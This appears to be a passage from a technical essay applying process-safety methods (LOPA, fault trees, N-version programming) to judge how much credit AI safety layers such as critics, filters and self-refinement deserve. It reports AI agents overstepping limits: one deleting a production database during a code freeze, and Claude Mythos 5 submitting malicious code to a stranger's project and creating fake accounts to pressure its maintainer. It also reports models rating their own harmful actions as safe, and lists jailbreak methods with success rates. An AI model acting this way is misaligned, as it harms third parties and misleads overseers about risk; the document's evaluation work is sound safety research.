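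A file-system permission blocks a deletion however the model wrote the command. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recounts a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live production database during a declared code freeze. The freeze was an instruction, so it worked only if the agent followed it. Afterwards, the vendor automatically separated development data from production data, improved rollback, and added a planning mode in which the agent cannot act. An analyst who credits only layers that do not depend on the base model could count the data separation, but not the freeze instruction.

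### Six things that two models can share

Layers that share no components may still share an origin. Ghanem studies software that AI models write, defend and test for security flaws, sometimes with one family of models in all three roles. The paper identifies six dimensions along which two roles can share an origin, and these apply equally well to a base model and its safety layers.

| Dimension | What the two have in common | Failure that passes between them |
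|---|---|---|
| Training data | Overlapping text and code | The same assumptions about what is normal, and the same poisoned examples |
| Model lineage | Base weights, a teacher model or an architecture | Attacks that work on both, and nearly identical errors |
| Training procedure and vendor | Safety training and test suites | A judge's preference for its own kind of output, and shared habits of refusal |
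| Tools and context | Agent software, prompts and retrieved documents | One malicious instruction or faulty setting that affects both |
| Method of checking | Learned judgement, instead of fixed rules or proofs | The blind spots of learned systems |
| Standard for the check | The same expectation or written specification | Mistakes in the specification, which every check then passes |

Ghanem points out that buying the critic from another company avoids a shared training procedure but removes only part of the shared lineage. Companies train on much of the same public text and may build on a common base model. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models. At least 62 per cent were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

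Common lineage does not explain every difference in performance, though. Xu and colleagues also ran their agent on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and compared it with the DeepSeek-V3.2 version against an attack that hijacks a model's reasoning. When the protected model was DeepSeek-R1, the attack succeeded 54 per cent of the time with the agent on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 24 per cent with it on GPT-OSS. The figures were similar, at 54 and 27 per cent, when the protected model was Qwen3-Thinking, which is related to neither of the agent's models. The gap therefore probably arose because GPT-OSS was better at recognising this attack, rather than because DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 come from the same family.

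Fixed rules and mathematical proofs avoid the blind spots of learned systems, and Ghanem says their weakness is coverage, not independence. A list of protected folders is unaffected by a language model's assumptions about a folder with "old" in its name, but it protects only the folders on the list. Even a fixed rule can share the last of Ghanem's dimensions, the standard for the check, with the agent. For example, an administrator who wrongly believes the exports are disposable might ask the agent to delete them and also leave them off the protected list. The agent and the filter would then both fail because of the same mistake, even though they share no software.

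Ghanem also expresses the overlap as a covariance, but presents the central claim as a hypothesis because nobody has directly measured whether models that write, defend and test software all fail together. An analyst can use the six dimensions to look for a shared cause, but not to measure its size. A strict analyst who finds such a cause has to decide whether to refuse credit altogether or to investigate further.

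### Calculating the strength of a guardrail

A layer that passes the independence test still needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD). The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces a white paper on AI guardrails, asks whether the familiar metaphor is too simple and how safety engineering could help make AI controls more specific. One weakness of the metaphor is that engineers can calculate a physical guardrail's strength before anything hits it, which is harder to do for an AI guardrail.

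An engineer can estimate the force of a lorry hitting a road barrier from the lorry's weight, speed and angle, and compare it with what the steel can withstand, but no such calculation exists for a classifier. How well a request is disguised can't be measured like weight, and a classifier's specification doesn't include how good a disguise must be to get past it. Xu and colleagues learned by running the attacks that their agent reduced one attack's success by a factor of 98 and another's by less than 2.

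Many of LOPA's own figures come from records, so the lack of a calculation is not decisive. The PFD of 0.1 for a relief valve with block valves rests partly on counts of block valves wrongly left closed. A developer could count a classifier's misses too. But attackers change their prompts when they find out what a classifier catches, so its measured miss rate may stop being accurate much sooner than a valve's.

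### Protection that gets no credit

Strict rules give no credit to some layers that do stop harm, a complaint engineers also make about chemical plants. AIChE's *Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) describes a butane storage sphere where one pair of level transmitters serves the control system, the alarms and the automatic shutdown. Under LOPA, an analyst could not credit the shared equipment, although it provides some protection, and the article recommends using a fault tree to work out how much.

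Too much strictness can also be dangerous. Bridges and colleagues report that the industry tends to overestimate risk, and that companies then install automatic shutdowns they don't need. These sometimes stop the plant needlessly, and accidents can happen during the restart. A firm that gets no credit for its critic might similarly add a crude filter that blocks legitimate work, or remove the critic because it doesn't affect the calculation.

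Defenders of the strict position can reply that a layer without credit still belongs in the analysis. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) reproduces a LOPA worksheet with a separate space for safeguards that don't qualify as independent protection layers. An analyst can list self-refinement there, so that the firm knows it exists and maintains it, without multiplying the risk estimate by its miss rate.

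LOPA's originators also offer a way to give partial credit. Where layers are not independent, Bridges and colleagues require a fault tree or an event tree, a diagram that follows one initiating event through the success or failure of each layer. Either can include a shared cause if the analyst identifies it and estimates its probability correctly. The Process Improvement Institute doubts that most analysts do. It knows of reputable companies that use a fault tree to justify sharing a valve between a control loop and a shutdown system, with a separate device to force the valve closed. It doubts that, over the life of the plant, those companies can control shared human errors such as leaving the valve locked open after a test.

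For language models, the probability of the shared cause is unknown. The two control loops reduced the risk by a factor of 93 because the shared processor caused only 1 per cent of each loop's failures. If it had caused half of them, the factor would have been 19. Plant engineers can justify the 1 per cent from long experience with logic solvers. A developer with two layers built on the same language model has no comparable record and would have to measure how often both layers miss the same cases.

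## The case for crediting only what tests of the whole stack show

An analyst can also decide how much credit to give safety layers by testing them together. On this view, independence is a measurable property of a pair of layers on a particular set of inputs. Two layers may fail independently on clumsy commands but together on well-disguised ones, so arguments from their design and separate tests of each layer can't establish how much protection the pair provides. The analyst has to run both layers on the same harmful inputs and count how many both miss.

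Testing the whole stack can give a different result from judging its layers by their design. A critic would earn credit if it caught most of the base model's harmful commands, even though it runs on that same model. A filter that let through the same commands as the critic would earn very little, even if the two shared no parts.

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by writing each one several times.

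### Programmers who never met

In N-version programming, several programmers each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs every version on each input, and a voter selects the majority answer. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two such programs, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Engineers expected programs written independently to fail independently, which would make joint failures very rare.

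Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independent work does not guarantee independent failures. Their model assumes that the programmers never influence one another. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

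P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two programs' failure rates gives only the squared average. This equals the joint failure rate only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Any spread in difficulty makes joint failures more common than this product.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together in 26 per cent of tosses rather than the 25 per cent expected if they were independent.

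The effect can be much larger. In one of their hypothetical populations, the average program fails on one input in 5,000. About 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, while the hardest cause a tenth of the programs to fail. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate that a majority vote among five versions would be wrong less than once in a billion inputs, but achieving that rate would take 17 versions. These numbers do not apply to a stack of safety layers, because one layer is enough to block a command and no majority is needed. But the variance in difficulty still matters wherever some harmful commands are harder than others for every layer to block.

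The model describes the average over many pairs of programs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. An engineer therefore has reason to expect some overlap in their failures but cannot calculate how much a given pair has without testing it.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran such a test. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that used radar reflections to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million tests.

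Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half the faults involved two or more programs, but a shared fault did not always cause shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Some programmers also overlooked one way that three points can lie on a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 were among the 231. A reviewer comparing the code could have found the shared mistakes, but would have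 struggled to say how often they would make programs fail together. An analyst who looks for a common origin in two safety layers has the same difficulty.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend beyond this one small application. They conclude only that extra versions may add less reliability than multiplying their failure rates would predict. According to Ghanem, two groups repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 agent-written programs for the same launch problem. The programs often failed together where the specification was hard or ambiguous, but a majority vote among three still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that a vote among five models' programs gave less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

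Some pairs of layers can fail together less often than independence would predict. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller studied forced diversity, in which programmers have to use different methods. By Ghanem's account, they showed that it can in principle have this effect when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A firm that pairs a critic with a rule layer is hoping for something similar.

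### A critic, a filter and 1,000 harmful commands

In the earlier example, the firm's critic and filter each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful commands, and 50 commands get past both. One possible explanation is that 200 of the commands are disguised, and that each layer catches every plain command but misses half of the disguised ones. If the two layers' misses are independent among the disguised commands, a quarter of those commands, or 50, get past both. Multiplying the layers' overall miss rates predicts only 10 commands.

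For any two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if the layers tend to miss the same commands. Here it is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. In Eckhardt and Lee's model it equals the variance of the difficulty, because both programs come from the same population and so have the same chance of failing on any given input. Layers of different kinds can have a negative covariance. If the filter had missed 10 disguised commands and 90 plain ones, it would still have missed 10 per cent on its own. But the critic catches all the plain commands and half of the disguised ones, so the pair would have missed only 5 commands, half as many as multiplying the two miss rates predicts.

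A covariance of 0.04 is hard to interpret, because how large it can be depends on the miss rates. Miss correlation (φ) puts it on a standard scale. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint miss rate as

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example the square root is 0.09, so φ is 0.04 / 0.09 = 0.44. However, φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the largest possible value as

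maximum φ = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

where p₁ is the lower miss rate. Suppose the firm swaps the filter for a poor one that misses 400 commands, including all 100 that the critic misses. The poor filter adds no protection, yet its φ with the critic is only 0.41, which is the maximum for those two miss rates.

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, ρ, divides the joint miss rate by the rate that independence predicts:

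ρ = P(both miss) / (p₁p₂)

A ratio of 1 means independence. Littlewood and Miller showed that a ratio below 1, which is better, is possible. In the original example ρ is 5, so the filter misses half (5 × 0.1) of the commands that the critic missed and reduces misses by only a factor of 2.

Ghanem devised the ratio for a model that writes code and another that checks it, so it also suits a base model and its critic. The tester divides the critic's miss rate on the base model's own harmful commands by its miss rate on harmful commands from elsewhere. If the critic misses half of the base model's harmful commands but only a tenth of those that people wrote for the test, ρ is again 5, and the critic depends on the initiating event.

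Reliability engineers usually describe common-cause failures with a beta factor, which Yang explains as the probability that a common cause also disables the other channels. For two similar layers, it is the share of one layer's failures whose cause also disables the other. The processor that caused 1 per cent of each control loop's failures had a beta factor of 0.01. Alijagic's equation for a shared component gives about 0.47 for the critic and filter. Under that equation, a shared cause defeats both layers on 47 commands, and both miss another 3 by chance.

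The beta factor matches the total of 50, but the example contains no shared cause of that kind, because no command is certain to defeat both layers. If the firm adds a third layer that, like the others, misses half of the disguised commands, 25 commands will get through. An engineer using the beta factor would expect about 47, because the shared cause would be assumed to defeat the new layer too, while one who multiplied the three separate miss rates would expect 1. A joint test of the original two layers cannot show how much the third will add, so the firm has to test all three together.

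Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of layers. If n independent layers each missed a share g of the cases, all of them would miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for n gives

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. In the example, 0.1ⁿ = 0.05, so n is 1.30, and the firm runs two layers for the protection of 1.3. Yang calls n the number of multiplication-equivalent layers, and found it much closer to 2 for a rule layer with a critic than for two critics.

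This number has a floor, which is its value when the best layer's misses are all shared by the others:

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln g

The floor is 1 only when the miss rates are equal. For the critic and the poor filter, g is √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2, so both n and its floor are 1.43. Yang therefore reports the floor beside each n. The table compares the three filters, each paired with the same critic.

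| Which commands the filter misses | Filter misses | Both miss | φ | ρ | n | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the disguised ones | 100 | 50 | 0.44 | 5 | 1.30 | 1 |
| Mostly plain ones | 100 | 5 | −0.06 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 1 |
| All that the critic misses, and 300 more | 400 | 100 | 0.41 | 2.5 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

The useless filter in the bottom row scores better on each of φ, ρ and n than the filter in the top row, which halves the harm. An analyst ranking the filters should instead use the number of commands that both layers miss.

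### What separate tests can establish

A firm that has tested its layers only separately can still put a limit on the joint miss rate. A command gets past every layer only if it gets past the best one, so

P(all miss) ≤ the lowest miss rate of any single layer

However the layers' failures are related, a stack misses no more attacks than its best layer does. If a critic and a filter each miss 10 per cent of attacks, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. Ten such layers could also all miss the same 10 per cent, so testing them separately justifies crediting one layer with a tenfold reduction in successful attacks and the other nine with no further reduction.

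Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use a related limit, the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound, which can also be calculated from each layer's separate rate alone. Their layers check different things, such as whether an agent's plan fits the user's intent and whether a robot can carry it out safely, so every layer has to succeed. If three layers each succeed 90 per cent of the time, all three succeed together at least 70 per cent of the time. Each added layer makes the worst case worse in that design, whereas in a stack where any one layer can stop the harm, it leaves the worst case unchanged unless the new layer is better than all the others.

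### The same harm, the same input and the whole stack

These formulas apply when every layer judges the same fixed set of inputs, but an attacker who fails to get past a layer will change the input and try again. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who study jailbreaks, therefore distinguish three quantities that earlier researchers had often confused.

| Quantity | What the testers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
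| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Attack each layer separately, with prompts tailored to it | Whether an attacker can get the same harmful behaviours past each layer |
| Prompt-level co-failure | Give every layer the same prompts | Whether the layers miss the same inputs |
| Assembled-stack residual | Attack the complete stack | How much harm gets through in use |

Only prompt-level co-failure is the joint miss rate in the formulas above. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured co-vulnerability but described it as defences failing on the same inputs.

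Suppose testers try to obtain ten harmful behaviours from a model protected by two layers. One layer rejects text that looks unlike ordinary language, and testers get six behaviours past it by writing fluent prompts. The other is a critic that judges what a prompt means, and they get the same six past it by putting the requests in code, so co-vulnerability is complete. But if each layer rejects all the prompts that got past the other, no prompt gets past both, and co-failure is zero. An attacker facing the complete stack might then find fluent prompts with a hidden meaning that work for two of the behaviours, or for none, and the testers could not have predicted which from either earlier result.

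Conversely, two layers may miss the same prompts in a fixed collection yet let different behaviours through when an attacker tailors prompts to each layer.

Testing the layers on the same prompts also leaves out their effects on one another. In a running stack, a layer may rewrite the prompt or send a command back, which changes what the next layer reads. Suppose a critic misses one harmful command in ten and returns each blocked command for another attempt. If the base model keeps proposing harmful variants and the critic's misses are independent from one attempt to the next, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. That is about four times the critic's miss rate, which was supposed to be the upper limit, because the limit applies to a single command and the wrapper allowed five. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that assembled stacks usually let through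 more than the separate results implied.

The scenario determines which quantity an analyst needs. When the coding agent misjudges the "old_exports" folder, nobody is searching for a weakness in the layers, so prompt-level co-failure on realistic commands is a fair basis for credit, as long as the layers only block. If the layers change one another's inputs, or the scenario includes an attacker, the analyst needs the assembled-stack residual. Co-vulnerability can show a firm which harmful behaviours its layers protect against least, but it does not provide a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

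### Only the inputs in the test

Opponents of this position can object that a measurement covers only the inputs tested. This is a serious objection because even the mix of inputs can change the result. The table shows results for the original critic and filter on 1,000 harmful commands as the number of disguised commands varies.

| Disguised commands | Each layer misses | Both miss | ρ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
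| 40 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 1 | 0 |

In a test made up entirely of disguised commands, the layers appear to be perfectly independent. If the firm tested only plain commands, neither layer would miss any, and φ would be undefined. Yet in every row the filter stops half of the commands that get past the critic. The filter's miss rate on those commands is therefore better than ρ or φ for predicting results on a different mix of plain and disguised commands. It still can't be used to predict how the filter would handle a kind of disguise that the test left out.

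Attackers make the problem worse. Yang tested the layers on labelled agent actions, without an adversary adapting to them, and warns firms not to treat an n near 2 as protection against someone who looks for what both layers miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the older engineering models assume a fixed distribution of demands, whereas an attacker chooses the demands after studying the layers. They conclude that a diversity figure applies only to the stack, adversary and target model used in the test. Testing with a weak adversary tends to make the layers look more diverse than they are. The method also works less well on strong defences, because a layer that almost never fails in testing produces too few misses to compare.

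Ghanem recommends that testers measure ρ separately for each class of fault, because two models may fail independently on one class and together on another. Ghanem also advises them to repeat the measurement whenever either model changes, and to keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, since an attacker who learns the cases can prepare for them.

Supporters of joint testing can answer that the objection also applies to the other positions, because the miss rates they use come from particular inputs too. LOPA already limits each credit to one scenario. An analyst can record the filter's factor of 2 for that scenario, along with the commands, model versions and kind of attack used in the test. If the firm replaces the model behind the critic, the factor of 2 no longer counts until somebody runs the test again.

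## Self-refinement and the mistakes a model cannot see in its own work

The three positions disagree most about self-refinement, because one model serves as both the base model and the safety layer. Researchers have been testing since 2023 whether a model can catch errors it has just made.

### Draft, critique, rewrite, stop

In self-refinement, the base model criticises and rewrites its draft until it reports no more faults or reaches a set number of rounds.

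A harmful draft can survive because the critique misses the harm, or because the critique finds it and the rewrite fails to remove it. For a single round,

PFD = m + (1 − m) × r

where m is the share of harmful drafts that the critique misses, and r is the share of the others that are still harmful after the rewrite. If the critique misses half and a fifth of the rewrites fail, the PFD is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

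That figure leaves out any harm the loop adds. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 commands, of which 10 are harmful. With a PFD of 0.6, six of the ten remain harmful after the loop. If rewriting also turns two of the 990 harmless commands into harmful ones, the output contains eight harmful commands, and the risk falls by a factor of 1.25 instead of 1.67.

Raising the limit on rounds helps only with faults that the model has found but not yet fixed. The program stops when the model reports no faults, so a critique that misses a fault also ends the search for it.

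Madaan and colleagues introduced this loop in 2023 under the name Self-Refine and reported that it improved a model's outputs. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as a test result, and that their attempts sometimes made answers worse. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, as described in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), similarly found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected itself using only feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. The two 2023 results are compatible if the well-suited tasks are those where faults, such as clumsy sentences, are visible on rereading. A wrong inference is harder to spot when the reviewer would make the same one.

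### The same error in two places

When a model fails to correct an error, it may lack the knowledge to recognise the error, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by inserting the same error once in the user's message and once in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continues. The question and surrounding words are also identical, so only the marker that identifies the speaker changes.

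In Tsui's simplest example, the question is 1 + 1. When the user's message included the answer 3, the model replied that this was wrong and explained why the answer is 2. When the same wrong answer appeared in the model's own turn, the model ended its turn without correcting it.

The score, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot, is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

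If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's and in 28 of 100 when the error is its own, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. A score of 0 means the model reaches the right answer equally often in both cases.

Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school-level maths problems with errors that another model had inserted into the working, and 448 maths solutions containing genuine errors by language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning before answering. It was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The average on tasks outside mathematics, such as logical deduction and keeping track of objects, was 62.8 per cent.

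Tsui's comparison is close to a direct test of independence from the initiating event. LOPA requires that a layer work just as well after the base model has gone wrong as it does otherwise. Tsui measures how well a model corrects an error that appears to come from the user, and how much of that ability remains when the error appears to be the model's own. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio has a similar purpose, but it compares a critic's misses on two different sets of commands, one of which may be harder. Tsui uses the same error in both conditions, so difficulty can't explain the gap.

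Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, with no training. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train models to follow instructions, most of which contain no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Such words are common in training data written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples of this data cut its blind spot by 76 per cent. Reasoning models themselves either had a small blind spot or corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

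This doesn't settle the matter in favour of self-review, even though the strongest current models all reason before they answer, because Tsui inserted the errors. A model that would never have written 1 + 1 = 3 knows enough to correct it, but a deployed model reviews its own errors, which it often made because it didn't know better.

### Errors of the model's own making

Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, in mathematics and in factual questions. When Tsui moved these errors to the user's message, so that they appeared to be somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. This reduced the number of uncorrected errors by a factor of at most 1.12. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the remaining errors, whoever appeared to have made them.

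A model can thus miss its own mistakes for two reasons. It may fail to use what it knows because the error is in its own turn, which is the failure the blind spot measures. It may also still lack the knowledge that would have prevented the error. A blind spot of zero rules out the first reason but not the second.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to safety. They asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. The models rated an action either straight after producing it or in a new conversation, where it was presented in the user's message.

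In a test on code patches, working patches scored higher than broken ones 99 per cent of the time when rated in a new conversation, 92 per cent when rated one turn after the patch, and 89 per cent when rated in the same response as the patch. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch containing a security flaw that hidden instructions had led it to write. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked a confidential document and then rated the leak's risk at 0 out of 10, though it had rated the same action 9 or 10 in a new conversation.

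Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce the bias. The bias came from where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers often test a reviewing model on prepared examples written by people or other models, where the bias is weak or absent. A firm that tests self-refinement this way will measure a lower miss rate than the layer has in use.

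The two studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. Tsui found almost no blind spot in reasoning models, while Khullar and colleagues found that giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. Tsui's use of inserted errors may account for part of the difference, since Khullar and colleagues found much less bias on material that the model had not produced. The tasks also differ, because a model that rates a finished patch has already committed to its answer, while one that corrects a sum halfway through is still working on it.

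### Progressive Self-Reflection and ReasoningGuard

The best evidence for self-review in safety comes from two methods that interrupt the model while it is still writing. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) describes one of them, Progressive Self-Reflection. After every 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a program adds a sentence prompting the model to check whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. The program then compares the probabilities the model gives those two words as the next word. If "harmful" is more likely, the program deletes everything written since the last checkpoint that passed, and the model continues from there. Otherwise, the program removes the added sentence and the model continues. Ordinary code compares the probabilities and deletes the text, so the model supplies only the judgement and the new text.

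The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two small models before and after the researchers added checks that continue to the end of the answer. HEx-PHI is a collection of harmful requests, and the other rows list ways of disguising such requests or pressing the model to answer them.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Factor | Qwen2.5-7B before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
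| HEx-PHI requests | 77.5 | 5.9 | 13 | 44.4 | 3.2 | 14 |
| GCG (optimised strings of characters) | 73.9 | 15.8 | 4.7 | 43.5 | 3.4 | 13 |
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 86.6 | 29.1 | 3.0 | 88.7 | 0.6 | 150 |
| PAIR (rewording by another model) | 28.6 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 36.7 | 20.4 | 1.8 |
| CodeChameleon (requests hidden in code) | 96.4 | 60.5 | 1.6 | 93.3 | 30.2 | 3.1 |
| Language games | 88.6 | 46.2 | 1.9 | 95.8 | 84.8 | 1.1 |

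These factors are better evidence than a reviewer's accuracy on prepared examples, because they come from running the model with and without the check. On HEx-PHI, both models pass the tenfold threshold that LOPA practitioners use, and their scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. But the factor depends heavily on the attack because, as Phan and colleagues explain, the method can act only on what the model recognises as harmful. If a disguise keeps the model from recognising harm while it writes, it will often do the same during the check. All these attacks also predate the defence, so nobody designed them to get past it.

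More checkpoints brought rapidly diminishing returns. With one checkpoint, the success rate of HEx-PHI requests on the Llama model fell from 77.5 to 11.1 per cent, a factor of 7. A second checkpoint lowered it only to 9.9 per cent, whereas an independent and equally effective one would have lowered it to 1.6 per cent.

The researchers also compared their method with separate guard models on a larger Qwen model. It matched or beat most of them on many tests, which supports the view that self-review can work as well as some dedicated filters. But on CodeChameleon, self-reflection reduced the attack success rate only from 75 to 31 per cent, while two small classifiers that read only the user's request reduced it to zero.

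ReasoningGuard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Reasoning Guard*, 2025) intervenes in the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Wang and colleagues observed that such models may identify a malicious request at the start and still work out harmful steps later. Their program uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, to find the point where the model stops restating the request and starts to work on it. There it inserts a question, beginning with "Wait", about whether a responsible AI should be answering. It then samples several continuations and keeps the one that draws most on the inserted text.

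The position of the phrase mattered a good deal. At the start of the reasoning, it kept harmful outputs on one set of requests to 4 per cent or less, but it also made the model refuse many harmless requests. The model scored at most 0.56 out of 1 on a test of such needless refusals, where a higher score is better. With the phrase at the point the program had chosen, harmful outputs fell to 2 per cent and the score rose to at least 0.81. Every version in this comparison includes the phrase, so the comparison can help a designer decide where to put it but cannot show by what factor the phrase reduces risk.

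### An attack that the model called harmful

A more recent case involves a far stronger model and an agent's actions instead of its words. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

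In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident with simulated tools. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary of their work. The investigators took such a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated, for example, that the maintainer was a real person and outside the scope of the exercise. They then started the model from each version and either let it resume the task or asked it a direct question about the attack.

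Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. But with about four clarifications, it began to answer the question more often than not by saying that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though Järviniemi and colleagues suspect it may have recognised the test. The wording of the question matters, because the researchers found a clear gap in just three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

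A correct judgement did not reliably stop the action, which is worrying for self-refinement because the loop assumes that a model will fix the faults it finds. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The formula for the loop counts this failure in r, the share of faults that the model finds and does not remove, and a test that scores only the critiques would not detect it.

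The judgements also got worse. When the investigators questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of its attack, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. The evidence did not support that shift. Another model reviewed the simulated tools' output and judged that in 18 of 25 runs it pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise. One common argument was that an AI must be running the project because it contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. A review at the end of a long task, when more harm is already under way, could therefore be less reliable than one at the start.

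### What a fresh context removes

In the Mythos 5 tests, AISI's direct question changed the model's task from carrying out its plan of attack to judging it. The model read the same summary, including the plan, in both cases, so the results do not show whether a firm need only ask the model again in a new conversation. When the summary contained few clarifications, the model's usual answer would have let the attack through.

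A fresh context removes more, because the reviewer sees only the finished work, without the earlier reasoning, the commitment to a plan or any instructions planted in the conversation. Song tested how much this helps by inserting 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts and having Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The results are given as F1 scores, which combine the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that were found.

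| Review | Share of errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| New session, with the original prompt | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, two reviews | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Review in a new session clearly outperformed a second review in the same session, but it had no established advantage over a single same-session review. Song withdrew an earlier claim of such an advantage after finding that the records of one run could not be verified. The study is small, and the inserted errors were again not the model's own, which would tend to hide the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. Every kind of review still missed more than 70 per cent of the errors, far too many to justify a tenfold credit, whether or not the reviews were independent.

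A model has the same weights in a fresh context, and so the same knowledge and gaps from training. In the coding agent's case, a new session would leave out the reasoning that led to deleting "old_exports", but it would still include the folder's name, which could mislead the model again.

### A layer or a better base model

Specificity is the easiest of the four LOPA tests for self-refinement to pass. LOPA requires a safeguard to be designed for a particular hazardous event, so an instruction to check whether a command permanently deletes data that has no backup could pass, but an instruction to look for faults in general would fail.

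Self-refinement fails on independence, and the experiments show that relying on the base model affects the results as well as the design. Its dependability varies with the scenario, from a factor of 13 or 14 against plain harmful requests to a factor of 1.1 against language games. Auditing is possible because the program can log each draft, critique and rewrite, but auditors have to use drafts the model wrote itself.

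If self-refinement fails these tests, an analyst can still count its benefit by treating the model and its review loop as one improved base model. A plant engineer would likewise treat a more reliable control loop as a lower frequency of initiating events, not as an extra safeguard. The analyst measures how often harmful proposals come out of the loop and uses that number as f₀. If the agent made ten harmful proposals a year without the loop and makes six with it, f₀ is 6 and self-refinement gets no PFD of its own. The count includes failed rewrites and any harm that rewriting adds. This method also suits reasoning models, which do some of their reviewing before they produce an answer, so there is no clear boundary between the model and the layer.

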